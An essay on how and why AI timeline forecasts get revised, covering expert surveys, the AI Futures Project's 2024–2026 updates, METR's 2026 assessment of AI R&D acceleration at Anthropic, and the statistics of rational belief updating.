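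Some evidence pointed the other way. In 2011, Legg also expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Readers who later checked this prediction thought DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, came close to fulfilling it, though Gato would have been about three years late. One of them thought a determined team could have built something similar by 2019.

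Whether the evidence since 2011 was encouraging also depends on what Legg meant by "human level AGI", which he forecast that year. By 2025 he was forecasting "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, so a 2028 date for minimal AGI puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034. If he meant full AGI in 2011, his December 2025 forecast was slightly later than his old curve's updated median of June 2030, and the evidence had been mildly discouraging overall. If he meant something closer to minimal AGI, the evidence had been clearly encouraging.

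How far non-arrival should move a forecast also depends on the forecast's original shape. Around the time of the 2011 post, Legg gave an interviewer a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. This distribution is much wider than his log-normal curve. Non-arrival by late 2026 would have pushed its median past 2035, so keeping 2028 would have taken even stronger evidence.

### Surveys of AI researchers

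Groups of forecasters can also keep the same date for years. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when they expected high-level machine intelligence. They asked the researchers to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

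AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the second survey repeated almost all of the first survey's questions and that both went to people who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences. Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019 with a different definition of high-level machine intelligence, so its dates are not directly comparable.

| Survey | Date with a 50% chance of arrival | Wait |
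|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | About 2059 or 2060 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* describes the 2022 result as about eight years less than the one in 2016. The forecast wait did shrink by that much, but six of those years had passed between the two surveys, so the forecast date moved only a year or two earlier. Then, between the summer of 2022 and the 2023 survey, the date moved 13 years earlier.

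Researchers could have learned something between 2016 and 2022 even though their median date stayed near 2060. If they had believed in a constant, known hazard rate, six years without arrival would have moved the date from 2061 to 2067. For the date to stay near 2060, they must either have seen enough progress to offset the wait or have thought from the start that arrival before 2022 was very unlikely. Because the median was 45 years away in 2016, the second explanation could account for most of the stability.

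The passing of time cannot explain the later change, because it can only push a date back. The 2022 survey closed in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. These releases are the obvious candidates for the cause, but the surveys did not test this, and the respondents were not all the same between surveys.

Small changes between surveys mean little. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts had to turn all of these into a single curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that this means fitting a distribution to each person's answers and then combining the distributions, and that both steps require judgement. Those choices could easily account for a shift of one or two years in a date almost 40 years away.

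The wording of a question can change a forecast more than several years of progress. The 2023 survey also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This sounds close to high-level machine intelligence, since occupations are made up of tasks, but the date with a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. In the 2022 survey, it had been 2164. A researcher who gave the 2023 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence one year and its date for all occupations the next would appear to have pushed their forecast back by decades, perhaps without having changed their mind.

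## Finding the cause of a revision: AI timelines from 2024 to 2026

A forecast date can change for four reasons: the wording of the forecast changes, new facts about the world emerge, time passes without the predicted event happening, or the forecaster corrects their reasoning. Readers often see only the new date and assume that new facts caused the change.

The cause of a revision matters to anyone who relies on other people's forecasts. If a forecaster moves a date three years later because AI progress has slowed, everyone else has a reason to consider doing the same, but if the date moved because the forecaster found a mistake in a spreadsheet, people who never used that spreadsheet learn nothing about AI from the change.

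### Changing one thing at a time

The cause of a revision is easiest to identify when a forecaster updates either the facts or the reasoning, but not both. Tom Davidson built a model of how AI would automate its own development. With his original figures, it predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the same model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer figures. Because the model's reasoning stayed the same, the new facts account for the whole change.

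Most revisions have several causes. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster thinks AI's ability has to double four more times, at six months per doubling, which puts arrival in January 2028. During the year, ability doubles every four months instead. The forecaster also realises that they set the required ability four doublings too low. The table shows the arrival date with and without each change.

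| | Expected pace (6 months per doubling) | Observed pace (4 months per doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| Original finish line | January 2028 | May 2027 |
| Corrected finish line | January 2030 | September 2028 |

The forecast has moved eight months later after a year in which AI progressed faster than expected. How much of this change each cause explains depends on which is applied first. If the forecaster starts with the new data, the date moves eight months earlier, and the correction then moves it 16 months later. If the forecaster starts with the correction, the date moves 24 months later, and the data then move it 16 months earlier. The results differ because an extra doubling adds less time when progress is fast, and neither order is better. Forecasters can show readers both by publishing four dates: the original, the date with only the new data, the date with only the correction, and the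 date with both.

A forecaster can easily isolate the effect of time by working out how far the old median moves just because the predicted AI has not yet arrived, before considering any other news. If the question has changed, they can answer the old question again as well as the new one.

### Changing a forecast by thinking

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a forecast. It assumes that forecasters have already worked out everything that follows from what they know, which nobody has time to do. The statistician I. J. Good therefore studied what he called dynamic probabilities, which can change through thinking alone.

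One of Good's examples, from the 1970s, was computer chess. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules determine whether White can force a win, so no information is hidden. A chess program can still reasonably give White a 60% chance at first and 90% after a few minutes of calculation.

AI timelines can easily undergo this kind of change. Someone might know that AI can do tasks that take a person an hour, that this length doubles every six months, and that AI could replace them once it can do tasks that take 1,000 hours. They might still guess that this is 15 years away. If they did the calculation, they would find that about ten doublings remain, which take five years. Their forecast would move ten years earlier without any news about AI.

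A forecaster who changes a date without new evidence may therefore be fixing an earlier mistake, though the new reasoning can also be wrong. A principle similar to conservation of expected evidence applies here, so a forecaster who already expects careful thought to push the date back should push it back now.

### Lifland's reasons, December 2024 to November 2025

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has published reasons, with dates, for the changes in his median forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The group calls such AI Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

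| Date | Lifland's median | Reasons he gave |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the group's model gave shorter timelines than he expected. AI also scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model put a superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028. |
| July 2025 | 2033 | The group corrected its model. There was also evidence that AI tools could make programmers slower. |
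| November 2025 | 2035 | He saw intermediate results from a new model. |

Only two of the four entries include anything that happened outside the group's own modelling, and both also include modelling. Over these 11 months, Lifland's median moved from 2032 to 2035, while METR's time horizons were growing faster than their long-run average. Someone who saw only the change in his median could easily have concluded that AI had progressed less than he expected.

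Like Good's chess program, a model such as the group's works out the consequences of assumptions its builders already hold, so its output can surprise them without adding new information about the world. Lifland was sensible to move only part of the way towards the model's dates. In April 2025 he put a superhuman coder in 2030 rather than 2027 or 2028, and added a year to get his date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Three months later the group had found errors in the model, and if he had adopted its dates in full, he would have had to reverse a much larger change.

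### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025, moving its forecast for a superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. The group said its median for full automation of coding had shifted by roughly three to five years, and that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons and adds a guess about how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. It then adjusts for slower progress because computing power and staff can't keep growing at recent rates, and for faster progress because AI helps with research. For the period after AI has automated coding, the model estimates how quickly AI will acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. When AI matches the best human researchers at this, it becomes a Superhuman AI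 Researcher, and a company no longer needs human researchers.

Most of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help with research before it could fully automate coding. Small differences in this estimate have large effects. Remaining research that would take six years without AI would take three if AI doubled the average speed, but five if AI raised it by only 20%.

The new forecasting model conflicted with Daniel Kokotajlo's intuition that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away. He thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, but he still gave the intuition some weight. With Lifland's settings, the model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he chose a later date, mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Both were deciding how far to trust a calculation, and no new AI system could have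 settled that for them in December.

### Mostly facts in April, mostly modelling in August

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project attributed both changes to faster progress than expected in AI agents that write code. Three newly evaluated models had continued the fast recent trend in METR's time horizons. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

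Some of the change came from new measurements of old models. METR had revised its set of tasks, and the trend was steeper on the new set. This was real information, but about progress that had already happened. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half, because of the steeper trend, the new models and further analysis of the existing data.

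Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for the Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he now thought one-year tasks would be enough. That removes about 1.6 doublings in task length. If growth is a simple exponential with a doubling every four months, the lower threshold accounts for about six months of his roughly 18-month revision. Nobody can measure the right threshold in advance, so this part of the revision is a judgement, and another forecaster could accept all the data without making it.

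The choice of method also affected the group's comparison of events with its *AI 2027* scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, based on an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. By July new data had raised the main estimate to about 75%, so the choice of method changed the result at least as much as five months of new data did.

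The group's next update, on 16 August, barely changed the dates but changed much of the reasoning. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists serious weaknesses in the old method. It was unclear what time horizon the Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagreed strongly about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially as AI improved, which could greatly change the forecast date. The group therefore added two methods, based on how much AI speeds up programming and on AI companies' revenue.

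The near-identical dates from the three methods made Kokotajlo more confident, but the same people chose the inputs for every method, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would have been from three separate groups. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, although Lifland had seen a simpler model's output before he set some of his figures.

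The August update's new assumption, that nothing would slow development down, also affects the probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance of arrival before 2029, which allowed for a 20% chance that governments would slow AI down enough to prevent it. Under the new assumption, the same beliefs give a probability of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%.

Nobody can apply this correction to the group's real figures, because the redefinition may have changed the question for only some of the forecasters. The group's supplementary material had implied that the earlier dates allowed for slowdowns, but some forecasters had assumed, without much thought, that there wouldn't be any.

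### Greenblatt's revisions in both directions

In an August 2025 Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He had thought it plausible that time horizons would reach eight hours by that month as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but time horizons were still shorter than that. Redwood Research noted that even the year's faster growth might have come from a single jump with OpenAI's o3 model, followed by progress at the usual rate.

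The size of this revision depends on which record of the old forecast is used. In the August post, Greenblatt gave his median at the start of 2025 as the start of 2033. In a later comment, he gave that same median as about January 2032 and said it had since moved to January 2034. He explained that he had partly reconstructed the earlier figures and might have quoted different ones at the time. If forecasters don't write down the full distribution, their account of an old forecast can change along with the forecast itself.

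In early 2026 he moved the other way. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he said his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 had almost doubled, from around 15% to a little below 30%. A footnote gives 30% for a weaker milestone, at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, and perhaps 26% for full automation. His probability of full automation therefore rose from around 15% to perhaps 26%, and comparing 15% with 30% would overstate the change because the two figures are for different milestones.

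Greenblatt revised his forecast mainly because of facts about what AI could do. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both did much better than he expected. He didn't think this meant much by itself, because some models will always be larger steps than others, but Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations again. He had also watched AI complete programming projects that would take a person months, as long as it could easily check its own work. He had expected AI to handle easily checked tasks about four times as long as those it could handle on METR's tests, but the factor now looked more like 20.

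The post also contains an example of Good's idea. Greenblatt wrote that he had moved a moderate amount towards longer timelines over the previous week just by thinking about the question. He called his guesses unstable but still gave them to the nearest percentage point, because he expected rounding to make them slightly worse. An unstable guess can still be worth stating precisely, because a forecaster may expect to change it after more thought without knowing in which direction.

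He also said in advance what would change his mind. Anthropic had reported that staff using its Mythos model felt about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he interpreted this as a claim that AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. He thought this very unlikely, but said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it.

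### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November 2026 revisions came mainly from one source. Mother Jones reported that METR sent four researchers to Anthropic. They worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They examined data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews.

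Their central measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

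Infobae described several reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

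METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. The cause matters as much for a timeline as the speed of progress. Progress could slow again if a new training method had caused a temporary burst, but if AI caused the acceleration, better AI should speed progress up further unless something else gets in the way. METR saw no serious obstacle in the next 12 months but wasn't confident about this, having changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

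Outsiders can't check the attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

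Most readers' evidence, then, is that METR reached this conclusion after seeing confidential data. How much this should change their views depends on how likely METR would have been to reach the same conclusion if AI were not speeding up research much. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them toward finding one. But METR also acknowledged that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

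### From an acceleration to a date

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimates implied that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive. They pointed out that speeding up progress 1.7 times is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so staff must become more than 1.7 times as productive for a company's overall pace to increase that much.

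Their main tool was a form of Bayes' rule. The model produces many simulated futures, each with different assumptions. The forecasters kept only the futures that matched the speed-up METR had found and looked at when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in them. They also tried several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
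| Straight-line growth in research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the help AI gives per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The full model gave a later date when the forecasters also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May 2026, because the speed-up had grown faster than that in most of the futures they had already kept.

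Most of these methods give a date in 2027, but nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic. If its index overstates progress or its staff overrate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early. The forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down substantially. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's median had been the end of 2028 and Lifland's about 2030.

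The single figure of 1.7 also leaves out METR's uncertainty. At the low end of METR's range, progress at Anthropic was 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.24. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, so this result need not have surprised him. At the high end, AI's contribution would be about 2.6. A forecaster should average over these possibilities rather than keep only the futures with a speed-up of 1.7.

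The November revision was mainly a response to new facts, but it also involved an unfinished correction. Filtering the simulations means assuming that the model is sound and the observation is an unlikely event within it. A result with less than a 4% chance also suggests that the model might be wrong, so the forecasters looked for mistakes in it, but they reached no firm conclusion about what those mistakes were.

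One possible cause is the lower estimate of AI's early help with research, which had pushed the group's dates back in December 2025. METR's findings contradict this estimate more directly than they contradict any other part of the model. The correction may still have been the best reading of the evidence available at the time, and the earlier model did contain errors. By November, though, the intuition that the Automated Coder was at most five years away looked better than the calculation Kokotajlo had mostly followed instead.

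The November revision looks smaller than it was because the group changed its headline milestone. In August its main forecast was for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo expected in the first half of 2028. In November it was for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone. The two dates differ by less than a year, but Kokotajlo now expected the harder milestone before his old date for the easier one.

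### Whether the forecasters should have known earlier

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these revisions but asked what anyone had expected METR to find. In his second post on the subject, he wrote that people should have made many of the revisions months earlier. He made only minor changes himself after the report because he had already made the major ones.

The public record gives him some support:

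- By June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* showed that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day, though the company warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.
- In mid-August, as Benzinga (2026) reported, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. It also said it had become less confident in this assessment.
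- By September, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Leading meant completing most of a task from a general instruction, with a person overseeing it.
- In late September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5. It later estimated 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5, and METR's 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

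Much of this came out after the AI Futures Project made its August forecast, so it can't show that the forecast was careless at the time. The August disclosures also understated the acceleration. METR later judged that Anthropic's public risk report had done so, as Boston 25 News reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

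Earlier signs were also ambiguous. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Combined growth can speed up like this even if no single company's growth does. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether AI progress itself was accelerating.

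Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger for the weeks between late September and early November. How much forecasters should have revised their estimates in those weeks depends on how far they trusted Anthropic. Suppose someone gave a large AI-driven speed-up a 4% chance in August. If they thought Anthropic's later statements were three times as likely with such a speed-up as without it, their probability should have risen to 11%. If they then thought METR's report was ten times as likely with the speed-up as without it, their probability should have risen to 56%. This person would have made a large revision in November without having ignored any earlier evidence. Someone who thought Anthropic's statements were ten times as likely with the speed-up should have reached 29% before METR published, and 81% afterwards.

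Forecasters had reasons to give Anthropic's figures less weight. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and signs of rapid progress could attract investors. Outsiders couldn't see the data, and METR's access provided a check that another announcement from Anthropic would not have. But McCandlish's statement suggests that Anthropic was withholding details rather than advertising them, and giving its published estimates no weight at all would have been hard to defend.

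The publishing schedule may explain some of the delay. The AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts about once a quarter, so a revision in November can include changes of mind from September. Readers can't tell the earlier changes from the later ones unless the forecasters date their reasons, as Lifland did in 2025.

Mowshowitz also worried that some people had now shortened their timelines too much. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He had responded to the acceleration before the AI Futures Project did, but ended up with a later date.

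### A steady index at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI was not significantly speeding up AI progress. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to greater computing power and investment in the organisation.

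Google DeepMind's steady index was an on-trend observation, but it was informative because many people thought AI might already be accelerating research everywhere. If the models of 2026 were good enough to double any company's progress, Google DeepMind should have seen a similar acceleration, so its report counts against a general one. The two companies' results may differ because Anthropic has better coding models or uses them better, or because the indexes measure different abilities. Or other causes may account for more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR guessed.

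Ramez Naam's argument that real research lags behind the charts doesn't settle the matter either. He relied on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had published nothing as detailed, so he had little to say about Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

Google DeepMind's account soon changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing the newest models, which the October figures would have missed, or using a looser standard than a measured change in the index, and an updated index would show which explanation is right.

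Until then, how much the October report should count depends on the question. The AI Futures Project forecasts when the first company will have a Superhuman AI Researcher, so steady progress at one competitor matters less to its forecast than an acceleration at Anthropic. For a forecast of when several companies will reach that level, the two reports should count more equally, and the November evidence justifies a smaller revision.

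## Judging a forecaster by the path of their revisions

Nobody can score an AI timeline until AI arrives or the forecast dates pass, but forecasters who publish regular updates leave a record of their revisions long before then. Good reasoning can lead a forecaster to keep moving their date earlier, which looks like slowness to learn, or never to move it, which looks like stubbornness.

### Steady movement in one direction

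In a public Facebook post, Yudkowsky described a slightly better reasoner as someone who changed their mind years ago and now watches other people slowly move in the same predictable directions. That person's remaining beliefs could then follow "a random epistemic walk". He also wondered whether Metaculus would give saner answers if it predicted what its own forecast would be in three years. The idea is that forecasters who can tell which way their opinion will move should move it now.

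A critic replied that good forecasts often move in a predictable direction. Conservation of expected evidence allows this, as long as a small chance of a larger move the other way balances the many small moves.

Questions with a deadline usually work this way. Suppose forecasters are asked whether a head of state will die before a certain date. Each day the leader survives lowers the probability a little, while a death would raise it to 100% at once. A good forecaster's estimate will therefore usually fall gradually until the deadline, but anyone who went straight to zero to get ahead of the trend would be overconfident.

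In the critic's other example, the passing of time has no such effect. In January 2022, a forecaster might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning the coming French presidential election. If they could have learned the result immediately, there was a 60% chance that their forecast would rise to 100% and a 40% chance that it would fall to zero. Smaller pieces of news also tend to raise the forecast more often than they lower it, because a candidate who is going to win usually gets better news before the vote. If good news raises the forecast to 63% and bad news lowers it to 54%, good news has to be twice as likely as bad news for the average forecast to stay at 60%.

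Forecasts of dates can drift for a similar reason. The invented forecast at the start had a mean of 2031 but gave a 70% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. The mean will eventually settle on the true date, so it will probably end up before 2031. It would be normal for this forecaster to make many small moves towards earlier dates and, rarely, a much larger move towards a later one.

Other people moving towards your view does not prove skill either. Suppose a crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance and nine of them happen. Someone who said 99% every time will have seen the crowd move towards their position nine times out of ten. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is twice the square of the gap between 100% and the probability given to what happened, so lower scores are better. The crowd averages 0.180 and the bolder forecaster 0.196, because the bolder forecaster's extra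 penalty on the one miss outweighs their small gains on the other nine events.

One commenter defended a weaker version of Yudkowsky's view. People are often slow to change their minds, and slow forecasters produce steady drifts more often than good ones do. The commenter guessed that the drifts on Metaculus were about twice as likely if its forecasters were sluggish than if they were not, but admitted making up the figure. Using that figure, someone who initially saw a 50% chance of sluggishness should raise it to 67% after seeing a drift. A drift is therefore a reason for suspicion, but a record of accuracy on many questions would be much better evidence.

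The size of a drift can reveal more than its direction. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, points out that you should never give more than a 50% chance that one of your probabilities will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Otherwise your expected future probability would be higher than your present one.

Suppose the Metaculus forecasters, whose expected wait fell from about 50 years to about 5, first gave a 5% chance of arrival within ten years, then five years later gave a 50% chance of arrival by that same date. At the start, they should have put the chance of ever making such a large revision at 10% or less. Events with a 10% chance do happen, but the size of the change on Metaculus still supports Yudkowsky's complaint better than its steadiness does.

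### The case against updating all the way

When some people notice a trend in their own or others' beliefs, they recommend that whoever holds those beliefs "just update all the way", jumping straight to where the trend seems to be leading. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend), and a 65% chance that developers would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI existed. He realised he would be far more worried than that when he actually faced machines that outperformed people at science and strategy, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

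Forecasters can easily repeat his mistake with a timeline. To avoid it, they can imagine a future model, estimate what they would believe after seeing it, and check that today's forecast takes that estimate into account. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their risk today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. If they say 10% today because GPT-6 still feels unreal, they are ignoring a reaction they can already predict. The check works only if they trust that reaction. For example, people who are afraid of flying know they will overestimate the danger once they board, so their expected fear is no reason to raise their estimate beforehand.

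But a predictable rise may stop at a low probability. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and that one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile ahead saying so. You will probably see no sign there, and your risk will then rise to 10%. You can predict this rise with 80% confidence, but you shouldn't make it in advance, because the other 20% of the time your risk will fall to zero. You also shouldn't treat the rise as the start of a trend, since the missing sign is no evidence of how big the waterfall is.

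Sometimes a drift in a forecast should be partly reversed. Suppose several people you respect announce, one after another, that they now expect AI sooner, and all of them are relying on the same report. If you shorten your timeline a little after each announcement, you may count the same evidence several times. Shortening it further would then make the error worse, and undoing some of your earlier changes would correct it. This was a danger in November 2026, when many forecasters cited METR's findings at Anthropic.

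Updating all the way makes sense when a belief depends on a single claim and that claim turns out to be false. If your only reason for expecting AI after 2040 was an obstacle that developers have now overcome, there is no point in moving your forecast earlier one year at a time.

Carlsmith also warns against making small revisions just to look consistent. Someone who once put the risk at one in five million and now believes it is 20% should say 20%, even though their old forecast implied that they would almost certainly never change their mind that much. The old number was probably wrong, and moving to the new one in small steps would only prolong the mistake.

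### How much a forecast should move

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that uses the size of revisions instead of their direction. It needs two quantities, where p is the probability of an event:

movement = the sum of (new p − old p)² over all revisions

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be becoming more certain.

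The proof is short. If p is today's probability and q is tomorrow's, conservation of expected evidence requires the average of q to equal p. It follows that:

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p²

p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p²

The first line is the expected movement and the second is the expected fall in uncertainty. They are equal whatever kind of evidence arrives. No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so a forecast that starts at p must on average accumulate p × (1 − p) of movement by then.

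For the biased coin from the forum argument, the chance of three heads in a row starts at 51.2%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.512 × 0.488, or about 0.25.

| Result | Chance | Path of the forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 51.2% | 51% → 64% → 80% → 100% | 0.08 |
| First tail on the third toss | 12.8% | 51% → 64% → 80% → 0% | 0.68 |
| First tail on the second toss | 16.0% | 51% → 64% → 0% | 0.43 |
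| Tail on the first toss | 20.0% | 51% → 0% | 0.26 |

The four movements average 0.25 when weighted by their probabilities. But the most likely path rises at every step and has only a third of that movement. An unbroken rise is therefore the most common path for a forecaster who has made no mistakes.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The squared changes in their forecast should add up to 0.25, on average, over the next 208 weeks. If the forecast moved by the same amount every week, each squared change would be 0.25 / 208, or about 0.0012, so the forecast would move about 3.5 percentage points a week. A forecaster who published once a quarter would move by 12.5 points each time.

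Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* applies the same reasoning to the chance that humanity doesn't survive AI. If a probability starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time, it takes an average of 0.25 / 0.01², or 2,500, steps to reach 0% or 100%. Over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. Kwa expected fewer in practice because a few big events would account for much of the movement. He still thought an ideal market price should move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

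A commenter named Lawrence objected that the movement might come all at once. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years, equally likely at any time and with no advance warning. Your probability will then fall by an average of a tenth of a point a week if nothing happens, and jump to 100% if the catastrophe comes. The expected number of weeks with a change of at least one point is one half. An average can also mislead when the number of steps varies a lot. A forecast that starts at 1% and moves in one-point steps takes 99 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, but half the time it reaches 0% on the first step.

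The two later agreed that either pattern is mathematically possible, but that a sufficiently capable forecaster would almost always have some warning. They also advised against trying to update by one point every week, since it is better to think about the question than about how often you change your answer.

If a forecaster still gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 after three years, all 0.25 of the expected movement remains for the final year, or about seven percentage points a week. The results so far may have cancelled out or, like Ana's on-trend models, been equally likely whether or not arrival comes by the deadline. But if the forecaster had expected the forecast to stay still, they must have thought they would learn almost nothing about the fourth year from three years of AI progress.

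### What the test found

Augenblick and Rabin tried the test on 3,408 volunteers, who made 593,218 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Excess movement seems to be a personal habit, because people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second. Among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between the two halves was 0.71.

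Other sources of probabilities came closer to the ideal. A baseball website's estimates of each team's chance of winning, which an algorithm updates after every play, moved about 7% too little over 11,753 games. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, after the economists had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. By contrast, Brown and Chan (2025) found in *How Much Can I Make?* that people's expectations of their own wages moved more than five times as much as they should have. Their simulations suggested that measurement error was unlikely to be the whole explanation.

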